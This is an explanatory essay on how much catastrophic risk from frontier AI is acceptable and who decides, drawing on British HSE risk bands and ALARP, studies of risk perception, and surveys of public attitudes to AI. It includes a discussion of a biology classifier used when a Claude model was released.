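# How much catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable, and who decides

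## What does it mean to call a risk acceptable?

Acceptable risk is the amount of possible harm that a person, company or society will tolerate in exchange for an activity's benefits. The idea comes from fields where danger cannot be eliminated, such as nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry. Regulators in those fields have spent decades working out how much risk is too much. AI developers now face the same question, because a model capable enough in biology to help a drug researcher may also be able to help someone build a biological weapon.

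In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had to decide what risk was acceptable for a model called Claude Fable 5. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a would-be attacker "significant uplift" in biology, meaning help that the attacker could find nowhere else. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the company's two options. Anthropic could hold the model back until its filters improved, which would delay access for everyone by weeks or months. Or it could release the model with a classifier, a smaller AI system that would detect almost all biology questions and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic chose to release the model with the classifier, knowing that this would frustrate people with harmless questions. In August it narrowed the filter, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests.

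Classifiers miss things, and people look for ways around them, so some chance of a catastrophe remained under both versions of the filter. Anthropic accepted that chance when it released the model, though the announcement contains no figure for it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that any company that deploys a model necessarily accepts some level of risk, for instance a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the model's instructions. People who avoid one kind of risk are usually choosing another, as the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of industrial safety, observed of nuclear power in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). Much of the vocabulary below comes from that document, which HSE revised in 1992.

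### The terms

In everyday speech, people can call something "risky" because it is likely to go wrong, or merely because the result would be terrible if it did. In HSE's example, onlookers call a horse galloping at a high fence risky because of the harm a fall would do, even when a fall is improbable. Safety engineers define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. ISO 31000, the general international standard for managing risk, defines it more widely as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to a safety standard that counts only harm to people, on the ground that protecting life is the main aim here. Benefits are then considered later, as the reason for taking a risk.

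HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) defines a hazard as the potential to cause harm, and risk as the chance that the harm reaches someone. A vial of smallpox is a hazard wherever it is kept, but the risk depends on how securely it is stored. A model's knowledge of virology is also a hazard, and the risk depends on who can use the model, what they want and what obstacles they face.

Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence, so which models qualify changes as models improve. Catastrophic risk is the chance of a single event or process that kills many people or does damage on a national or global scale. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, which for Fable 5 means the risk with the classifier running.

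Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of being killed by an activity. It should be calculated for the people who are exposed to the danger. HSE points out that a national average risk of dying while hang-gliding is meaningless, because the risk that matters is the one to people who hang-glide. Societal risk is the chance that one event kills many people, and it can differ enormously between situations with the same individual risk. Suppose that each of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of dying this year. If the danger is scattered household accidents, about one of them will die. If the danger is a dam above their city, there is a one-in-a-million chance that it fails and drowns them all, and otherwise nobody dies.

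### Estimating and judging

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. People tend to treat analysis and evaluation as one step. Analysis estimates how likely and how bad the harm is. Evaluation compares that estimate with criteria that someone chose beforehand, and ends in a decision to go ahead, add safeguards or stop. A researcher can do the analysis without the evaluation. For example, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) converts the results of AI tests into yearly odds of a deliberate epidemic and leaves the decision about any particular model to others.

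Even a good estimate of a risk cannot settle whether the risk is acceptable. Two people can agree that releasing a model adds 100 expected deaths a year and still disagree about releasing it. One may think faster medical research justifies the added deaths, while the other may object to endangering people who will never use the model. More data would not resolve this, because they already agree on the estimate. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people below it while people further away share the benefits. HSE concluded that the people who bear the risks should make the final judgements about whether they are tolerable, with experts advising them, and that society should settle these questions as it settles other large transfers of burdens and benefits, through public discussion, representative institutions and the courts.

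The division between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it isn't perfectly clean, since values get into estimates too. To compare radiation with other dangers, HSE counted a cancer death late in life the same as an instant death at work, and it admitted that this biased the comparison against radiation. Its 2001 document adds that people who reject the values built into an assessment may reject the whole result, as happened with the plan to dump the Brent Spar oil platform at sea. This seems a good reason to state the assumptions openly, but it doesn't justify merging the two steps, because an analyst who adjusts an estimate to favour an outcome quietly takes the decision away from whoever was supposed to make it.

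### Unacceptable, tolerable, acceptable

HSE sorts risks into three classes. It would refuse an unacceptable risk whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. A broadly acceptable risk is so small that nobody needs to spend more on reducing it; most people treat lightning this way. Tolerable risks fall between these two classes. People tolerate a risk when they live with it to get certain benefits, are confident that someone is controlling it properly, and still expect that person to reduce it further where they reasonably can. HSE insists that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable", and that calling a risk tolerable does not imply that everyone would agree to have it imposed on them. The framework is old, but HSE states on its website that it has not changed and that HSE still relies on it.

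Writers on AI use "acceptable" more loosely. Koessler and colleagues mostly apply it to any risk that a company may take, and the passage they quote from the EU's AI Act, which requires that the residual risk of certain systems be "judged to be acceptable", uses the word just as broadly. In HSE's terms, the biological risk from Fable 5 could be tolerable at best. Anthropic runs an elaborate filter against it even though the filter annoys paying customers, and no company would do that for a risk it considered negligible.

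### Criteria that are not thresholds

A risk acceptance criterion is any rule that says when a risk may be taken. One kind is a risk threshold, a limit stated as the probability and severity of harm, such as "no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of killing a member of the public". Many criteria contain no such limit. A regulator may allow an activity if the operator uses the best available technology, however much risk remains. Another criterion is consent, which allows a surgeon to perform a dangerous operation if the patient agrees to it. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), an operator must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

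These rules can give different answers about the same release. Under best available technology, the answer would depend on whether anyone has a better classifier than Anthropic's. Under ALARP, it would depend on whether the medical and scientific help lost to an even stricter filter would be grossly out of proportion to the safety gained. Consent would be nearly impossible to obtain, since an epidemic reaches people who have never heard of the product. Koessler and colleagues note that choosing a criterion usually implies an ethical view about welfare, fairness or rights, which the people choosing rarely spell out.

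AI companies have mostly relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. A company that deploys a model on this basis accepts a risk without stating its size. Anthropic, for example, judged that its model Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon, but fell short of the next threshold, at which a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It held that judgement "with some uncertainty" and deployed Claude Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards.

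### Reading the numbers

When regulators state the size of a risk, they usually use powers of ten. One in ten thousand is 10⁻⁴, or 0.01%, and each step down is a tenth as likely. HSE's comparisons, from Britain around 1992, illustrate the steps. The last column shows the expected number of deaths each year among a million people who all face the risk.

| Yearly chance of death | Power of ten | Roughly the risk of dying from | Expected deaths per million people |
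|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻² | five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻³ | work in the riskiest jobs in industries such as mining | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | a traffic accident | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ | an accident at work in the safest parts of industry | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10⁻⁶ | a gas fire or explosion at home | 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10⁻⁷ | lightning | 0.1, or one death in ten years |

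A probability means little unless the event and the period are specified. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. They also cite British nuclear limits, under which a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. The aviation figure is 100,000 times smaller than the upper nuclear one, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the first covers a failure during one hour of one aircraft's flight and the second covers a person's death during a year of a plant's operation. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, 10⁻⁹ per hour amounts to 3 in a million per year, and for a fleet of 10,000 such aircraft it amounts to 3 in 100 per year.

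The same arithmetic applies to reactors, and HSE warned that the risk from a whole group of nuclear plants matters more than the risk from one. If a single reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a severe accident each year, 50 of them running for 40 years have about a 1-in-50 chance of at least one.

Percentages can also be ambiguous. A "0.01% increase" on a risk of 1% could mean a rise to 1.01%, if the writer is adding percentage points, or to 1.0001%, if the writer is multiplying. The first increase is a hundred times the second.

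Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. In an invented example, an epidemic that would kill a million people has a yearly probability of 0.10%, and releasing a new model raises this to 0.11%. The release increases expected deaths from 1,000 to 1,100 a year. If safeguards remove nine-tenths of that increase, the residual risk is 10 expected deaths a year. These figures are averages over many imagined years. In any one year, the release will almost certainly cause no extra deaths, but there is a very small chance that it will cause a million.

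The 100 added deaths, spread over the world's eight billion people, raise each person's yearly risk by about 1 in 80 million, which is an eighth of the risk from lightning. By the standard of individual risk, the release looks broadly acceptable even without the safeguards. But the societal risk is an added 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a million deaths. A company that reported only the individual risk would be accurate but would omit what most people would want to know.

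Righetti estimated the risk of epidemics started by lone individuals or very small groups. If AI systems became good enough at coaching laboratory work and planning attacks, and nobody added safeguards, the estimated yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to about 14,000 a year. The plausible range for the 14,000 figure is 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimate for the same scenario was 8,000 expected deaths a year.

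A separate survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts to estimate the yearly risk of any human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities. This equals 300 expected deaths a year, rising to 1,500. These totals are far lower than Righetti's mainly because the survey fixed the death toll at 100,000, while Righetti's model allows for epidemics that kill millions. Both sets of forecasters thought the abilities would multiply the risk by five or more, so their estimates of the relative increase are much closer than the totals suggest.

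### The Seoul commitments

Until 2024, setting limits on acceptable risk was mostly a matter for other industries. AI companies spoke of weighing benefits against harms, but Koessler and colleagues found no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm the companies would accept. On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta among the signatories, along with Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

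The companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA) promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and explain how it had chosen its thresholds. It would continue developing and deploying a model only if it assessed that the residual risk would stay below them, and would not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguard could achieve that. As the summit closed, the UK government announced that 27 nations had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

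The promise was voluntary, and the text contains no number. A company could define its thresholds by estimates of risk, its models' capabilities, the safeguards in place or other factors. "Intolerable" also marks only the upper of HSE's two lines, and a British nuclear regulator would still require the risk from a model just under that line to be reduced further. The companies were to set the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" that included their home governments "as appropriate". Each company also agreed to explain how, "if at all", the public, who would bear the risk, takes part in assessing it.

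## How can anyone find out which risks people accept?

HSE concluded that the people who bear a risk should judge whether it is tolerable. To find out what these people think, researchers can either infer how much danger they will tolerate from the risks they already take or ask them directly. Both methods grew out of arguments over nuclear power and other new technologies in the 1960s and 1970s, and both work less well when the danger is a catastrophe that has never happened.

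### Starr's accident statistics

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, published in *Science* in 1969, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr argued that a society settles by trial and error on an acceptable balance between the dangers and benefits of technologies it has long used. Accident records should therefore reveal the balance people want, and regulators could apply it to new technologies. Economists call such evidence revealed preferences, because it comes from what people do. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) quote the method's two assumptions: that national accident records show consistent patterns of deaths from technology, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to be useful for prediction.

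Starr measured the risk of an activity in deaths per person per hour of exposure, and the benefit in dollars per person per year. For voluntary activities such as hunting and skiing, the benefit was the money participants spent on them. For involuntary ones such as living with electric power, it was the activity's contribution to a person's income. Starr also looked at miners, whose wages rose with the accident rate.

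He drew three tentative conclusions. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The acceptable risk seemed to rise with about the third power of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous. And people seemed to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease, since car travel and commercial flying became widespread as their dangers fell to about that level.

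If these relationships were real, a regulator could calculate a limit for a new technology from its benefits and whether people choose to be exposed to it. Starr proposed limits for nuclear power. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites his upper bound of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year, which he justified as equal to "those risks of routine living which are normally accepted".

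### What happened when others refitted the data

Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with Starr's own numbers and could not reproduce most of his neat mathematical relationships. Because people in safe jobs get paid too, they treated only part of a miner's wage as payment for danger. They estimated that the basic work of coal mining earned about $2.00 an hour in 1967, and subtracted this from the wage. The remaining pay rose roughly in a straight line with risk, with no sign of a third-power relationship.

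For voluntary activities, the best-fitting curve showed risk rising with the 1.8th power of benefit. The involuntary curve was fitted to only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so their position on the graph was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen refitted the curve without that point, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit.

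These new curves cross, so the ratio between accepted voluntary and involuntary risks can't be fixed at 1,000. With powers of 1.8 and 6, each doubling of the benefit divides the ratio by about 18, until the accepted involuntary risk is the larger one. Otway and Cohen didn't trust the new curves either, since moving a single point would change them drastically. They agreed that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure matter to people, but considered any numerical estimate of the difference between voluntary and involuntary risks speculative.

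Starr's data points depended heavily on how benefits were estimated, as the value of electricity shows. Starr assumed that without electricity the United States would lose nearly a quarter of its national product, or about $1,000 per person. Otway and Cohen divided the utility industry's output by the population and got about $100, though they didn't claim that this figure was the right one. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold difference in estimated benefits becomes a thousandfold difference in acceptable risk, as large as the whole gap that Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

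Starr's classification of risks as voluntary or involuntary is also debatable. He counted driving and commercial flying as involuntary, presumably because modern life makes them hard to avoid, but many people choose to fly on holiday. As for the disease yardstick, Otway and Cohen pointed out that Americans' disposable income roughly quadrupled while participation in car travel rose about sevenfold. People may have started driving because they could afford cars.

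### Living with a risk and accepting it

The main weakness of the method is the assumption that people accept the risks they live with, and better data would not have fixed it. Otway and Cohen noticed that smaller coal mines had more accidents than larger ones but generally paid lower wages. Treated as a revealed preference, this would mean that some miners accepted more danger for less money. It seems much more likely that they had no better offer nearby or didn't know the accident rates.

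Behaviour is decent evidence of acceptance when people know the danger, can afford to avoid it and would bear the harm themselves. A weekend rock climber meets these conditions fairly well, but a family living below a dam may meet none of them. Accident records show the actual level of risk, as Otway and Cohen observed, but not what people believed about it at the time. Those beliefs may have been wrong, because people are poor at judging statistics by intuition.

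People's use of AI is even weaker evidence that they accept its risks. Minderoo (2026), an Australian foundation, found that more Australians were using AI every day than six months earlier, despite their concerns about manipulated images and video. But they may not know about other risks. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey of 960 people in the United States, suggests that people can use AI competently while being unaware of potentially harmful ways in which companies develop it.

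A simpler objection is that using a chatbot can't show that someone accepts a risk of catastrophe, because not using it would leave that risk unchanged. A person who deletes every AI app faces the same chance of dying in an AI-assisted epidemic as a person who uses one all day. Using a chatbot does show that the person finds its answers worth the subscription and the trouble.

Laws show which risks a society accepts only if they keep up with what voters want. A country may therefore leave AI development largely unrestricted even though its voters haven't accepted the danger. In an Australian survey discussed below, 83% of respondents thought regulation already lagged behind the technology.

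### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked people directly. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* they recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and asked them about 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power. Participants rated the risks and benefits of each numerically and judged how much safer, if at all, it would have to be before its risk was acceptable. The instructions defined an acceptable level of risk as the point at which more safety would no longer be worth what people would have to give up for it, even if that level was above the ideal of zero.

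The participants considered most existing risks too high, which is direct evidence against Starr's premise that society has already settled on a balance it finds acceptable. Their ratings also showed little systematic relationship between an activity's current risk and its benefit, but a relationship appeared once the researchers adjusted each risk to the level participants would accept. Starr's link may therefore describe how people think risk and benefit should be related better than how they are related now.

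Participants also rated each activity on nine characteristics, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is and how much dread it causes. Many of these ratings were correlated, and two underlying dimensions accounted for most of the variation in them. These dimensions helped predict how much risk participants would accept for a given benefit. Voluntariness mattered, as Starr had thought, but it was correlated with other characteristics.

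A sample of 76 civic-minded Americans cannot represent a country, let alone the world. The method also doesn't give regulators a probability they could adopt. If someone wants nuclear power to be ten times safer, the implied limit depends on how dangerous they think it is now, and they may be badly wrong.

Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarised the research that followed, including a study of 81 hazards. It describes one dimension as dread, which covers a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The other is unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. Dread predicted what laypeople wanted better than unfamiliarity did, and the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more they wanted its risks reduced and strictly regulated.

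When groups ranked 30 activities by risk, the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth because their rankings followed estimates of yearly deaths. The public's ranking may have been partly mistaken, but a preference for avoiding involuntary, unfairly distributed or catastrophic harms is a value, and knowing the death toll would not remove it.

### Where AI falls

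Slovic's 81 hazards did not include frontier AI, which didn't exist yet, so we can only infer its position on the two dimensions, though the inference seems safe. An AI catastrophe could kill many people who had no control over it, while much of the profit went to a few companies. The technology is new, its worst effects may be delayed, and its developers disagree about how dangerous it is. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey in which Americans feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they feared cyberterrorism or climate change.

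If AI resembles Slovic's dreaded and unfamiliar hazards, people will probably demand more safety from it than from cars or ladders with the same expected deaths. So a company can't assume that its model is acceptable because it adds less risk than driving. Small accidents may also have consequences beyond their direct harm. Slovic argued that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody at the time, had enormous consequences for the industry because people took it as a sign that the risk was poorly understood. People could draw the same conclusion from a minor incident with a frontier model, perhaps rightly.

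None of this gives a figure for how much AI risk people accept. Applying Starr's factor of 1,000 to AI would produce one, but the refitted data give no reason to trust it.

### The Australian survey

The most direct recent attempt to measure how much AI risk people accept is the 2025 edition of the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which questioned 933 Australians. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Eighty percent would support a 10-year delay in advanced AI if it cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

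Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, paraphrases these questions without quoting them. The exact wording matters because "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or human extinction, and respondents may answer differently depending on which they picture. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to 26 November 2025.

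The answer about delay shows only that most respondents would rather wait ten years and face a 0.5% risk than go ahead and face 5%. They might reject both if they could, so it doesn't show that they approve of a 0.5% risk. The question about climate change and longer lives comes closer to measuring a limit. If half the respondents refuse a 1% risk, the typical respondent's limit is around 1%, given benefits that no company has promised to deliver with its next model. For smaller benefits, the limit would presumably be lower.

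This is hard to reconcile with the demand for aviation-level safety. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample asked for AI to be as safe as flying but did not refuse a 1% chance of catastrophe. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would mean 8 million expected deaths, more than 50,000 years of airline deaths at Noetel's figure of 150 a year. Some respondents may have wanted aviation-level safety in general but made an exception for extraordinary benefits. Others probably took "as safe as aviation" to mean "very safe".

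SARA's findings on trust may be more reliable, because they don't depend on respondents understanding percentages. Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety. Under HSE's definition, people tolerate a risk only if they are confident that someone is controlling it properly. If technology companies control the risk, most Australians do not tolerate it in this sense, whatever its size.

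### Rebuilding the "4,000 times" comparison

The summary beneath Noetel's headline says that AI development is 4,000 times riskier than aviation. The article compares it to five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day. If each carries about 330 people, the crashes would kill roughly 600,000 people a year, 4,000 times aviation's annual 150 deaths.

The article doesn't show where the 600,000 comes from, but readers can work backwards from it. Over the 75 years to 2100, it adds up to 45 million expected deaths. The lowest forecast that Noetel cites is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which means the catastrophe would have to kill about 2.3 billion people on average. The article's other ratio, 30,000, gives a similar toll of 2.8 billion when combined with its 12% forecast. The comparison therefore seems to be based on a catastrophe that kills between a quarter and a third of humanity,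 perhaps as an average of extinction and lesser disasters.

On this reconstruction, the units match because both sides are in expected deaths per year. Noetel also mentions aviation's 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight next to the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Those two figures have different units, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless, but the 4,000 doesn't depend on that comparison.

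Comparing deaths from flying with deaths from AI mixes two kinds of evidence. The 150 deaths come from a long record of flights, while the 600,000 come from forecasts of an event without precedent. The image of daily crashes also makes a small chance of one enormous disaster look like a steady loss, even though the forecasters think there will probably be no AI catastrophe before 2100.

The choice of aviation as the comparison also matters. Spread over eight billion people, 600,000 deaths a year is an individual risk of about 1 in 13,000, slightly below the risk of a fatal traffic accident in HSE's table. A headline could have said just as accurately that AI is about as dangerous as traffic, but that would have hidden the possibility of billions of people dying at once.

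"Aviation-level safety" is ambiguous. It could mean no more than 150 deaths a year in total, or a 1-in-30-million risk of death each time someone uses the technology. If a billion people each used AI once a day at that second level of risk, about 12,000 of them would die every year, 80 times as many as the first meaning allows. The 94% who want AI to be as safe as flying haven't chosen between the two.

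### Surveys that ask something else

Few other surveys ask what level of risk is acceptable, and the closest ask about trade-offs without giving probabilities. Public First polled Americans for the news site Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, days after two Anthropic employees publicly estimated a 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity within ten years. According to *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI if that made the systems safer, while 37% would take the risk in order to lead. Forty-eight percent supported a pause in developing more advanced systems, while 31% wanted to continue.

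Other polls have found similar views. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. These answers are good evidence that many people want more caution than they are getting, but they don't show how much risk people would accept.

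Many more surveys ask how likely a catastrophe is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in financial losses. That definition includes an expensive cyberattack, which is surely not what the Australians had in mind when they turned down 20 more years of life. Comparing these estimates with SARA's 1% therefore doesn't show that AI is at least ten times too dangerous.

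Even if the definitions matched, an estimate of likelihood would not show what risk is acceptable, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at only 0.1% may still find that intolerable.

### Wording and small numbers

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 how much wording can shift a choice about lives. They asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected result, but only 22% chose it when it was described as one in which 400 would die. SARA's delay could likewise be described as a tenfold cut in catastrophic risk, from 5% to 0.5%, or as a rise in the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 95% to 99.5%. Fewer people might accept the ten-year wait if they were given the second description.

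Surveys about AI have shown similar instability. Early in 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans to choose among verbal descriptions of how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and estimated that 66% of the population would pick "not at all likely". In June it asked for a percentage chance by 2100 instead. The mean was 26% and the median 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. The public is unlikely to have changed its mind so much in a few months. Rethink Priorities warned that people who answer in percentages may not understand what different percentages imply.

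Survey answers can also depend on whether a question asks about respondents personally. Roy Morgan, an Australian polling company, found in October 2025 that people were more negative when asked about AI's effects overall than when asked whether it solves more problems for them personally than it creates.

New information can also change people's answers. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after an hour-long event at which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend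 and may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. But if an hour can change newcomers' estimates of likelihood this much, their views on acceptable risk may change just as easily.

Very small probabilities make these problems worse. SARA's percentages are already hard to picture, and the limits that safety regulators use are often thousands of times smaller. Most people have no feeling for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, though the first is 100 times as likely. Researchers can help by stating the odds as deaths per million people or by comparing them with familiar dangers, as HSE did, although the choice of comparison is another kind of framing.

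A better survey could check whether respondents react to the numbers. It would offer one group a delay that cuts the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and another group the same delay for a cut from 0.05% to 0.005%. The second cut prevents a hundredth as many expected deaths. If 80% of each group said yes, the answers would show that people want AI companies to be careful but would be useless for setting a limit.

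## How does the rule "as low as reasonably practicable" work?

A regulator can control a risk without first finding out how much of it people would accept. British law has done this for decades through ALARP, the rule that a risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. The rule took its modern form after a death in a coal mine.

### From a coal mine to an Act of Parliament

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when part of its side fell and killed him. A fossilised tree had left a hidden flaw in the rock. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to secure the roof and sides of every such roadway. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that doing so had not been "reasonably practicable". The National Coal Board argued that if it had to support this roadway, it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which would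 be too expensive.

The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in Edwards v National Coal Board (1949). The Board had to support only the roadways that needed it, but it had never worked out which ones did. Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, before any accident happens. The owner can leave the risk alone only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the sacrifice far outweighing the risk. So the owner has the burden of proof, and a precaution is still compulsory if the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk.

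Parliament put the same test into the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Employers must protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE's *Options assessment* notes that they owe the same duty to other people whom the work may affect. The European Commission later argued that employers should have an unqualified duty to keep workers safe, but the European Court of Justice dismissed its case in 2007.

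The numbers came later, after Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the government explain what level of nuclear risk was tolerable. HSE responded with its 1988 document. In 2001, *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the approach to all the hazards HSE regulates. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still treats this approach as central to its decisions.

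### The three bands

HSE attaches numbers to the boundaries between unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risks, but only for the risk of death.

| Band | One person's yearly risk of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | stop the activity or reduce the risk, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | between those limits and 1 in 1 million | reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
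| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in 1 million | usually nothing beyond good practice |

The bands combine three rules that HSE considers inadequate on their own. A limit on the risk that any person may bear can lead to decisions based on far-fetched worst cases. A rule that only compares costs with benefits would allow any risk if the benefits were large enough. A rule requiring the best available technology would make furniture manufacturers install the equipment that keeps medicine factories clinically clean. HSE mainly applies the limit on individual risk in the top band and the comparison of costs and benefits in the other two, and uses technical standards to support both.

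The limit for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider ..." is ten times stricter than the limit for workers. HSE says that both limits "rarely bite", partly because they were meant for the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999/2000, for example, the yearly death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. Most regulation therefore happens in the middle band.

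HSE also treats the limits as guidelines and adapts them to the case. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if the residents' yearly risk would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of the general limit for the public. Refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with making existing ones safe. The same reasoning would support stricter limits before an AI model's release than after it, especially if anyone will be able to download the model, because the developer could not recall the copies.

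An employer might try to get under an individual limit by replacing workers often, so that nobody is exposed for long. HSE prevents this by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed exposure, such as someone who works a 40-hour week.

### One in a million

HSE justifies the lowest boundary, a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, by comparing it with other risks. Averaged over a lifetime, a person in Britain has roughly a 1-in-100 chance of dying each year from any cause, and an extra one in a million raises that risk by only a ten-thousandth. People accept similar or larger risks when they use gas and electricity or travel by air. Many of these activities also save lives. Electricity, for example, kills about one person in a million each year but also lights homes and powers life-support machines.

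These comparisons show that one in a million is small, but they would support 1 in 500,000 or 1 in 2 million almost as well. The exact figure is a round number that HSE considered sensible. The comparison with average mortality is also less persuasive for groups with a low risk of death. In 1999, girls aged 5 to 14 had a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 8,700, so an extra one in a million would have raised their risk by nearly 1%.

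Lawyers call something *de minimis* when it is too small to warrant legal attention. The case for setting a *de minimis* level of risk is that attention and money are limited, and an inspector who spends a day on a trivial risk can't spend it on a serious one. Any workplace contains many hazards, and HSE thinks that making employers formally address them all would be "an excessive and largely useless burden".

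The case against it is that small risks add up. A person exposed to 100 separate activities, each with a one-in-a-million yearly risk, has a total yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000, which HSE would consider the limit for any one of them. HSE applies its bands to each hazardous activity, so every one of the 100 could pass. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), describes the bands in terms of a person's total risk. Applying them that way would address the problem, but a single company controls only its own share of the total.

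Small risks also add up across people. In the late 1990s, the average yearly risk of dying in a gas fire, explosion or poisoning in Great Britain was 1 in 1.51 million. That was below HSE's line, but nearly 40 people died each year. HSE still enforced the rules firmly because some landlords were endangering their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks.

If a technology exposes all eight billion people on Earth to a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year. If that risk comes entirely from a single catastrophe that would kill eight million people, the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, which hardly anyone would call too small to regulate.

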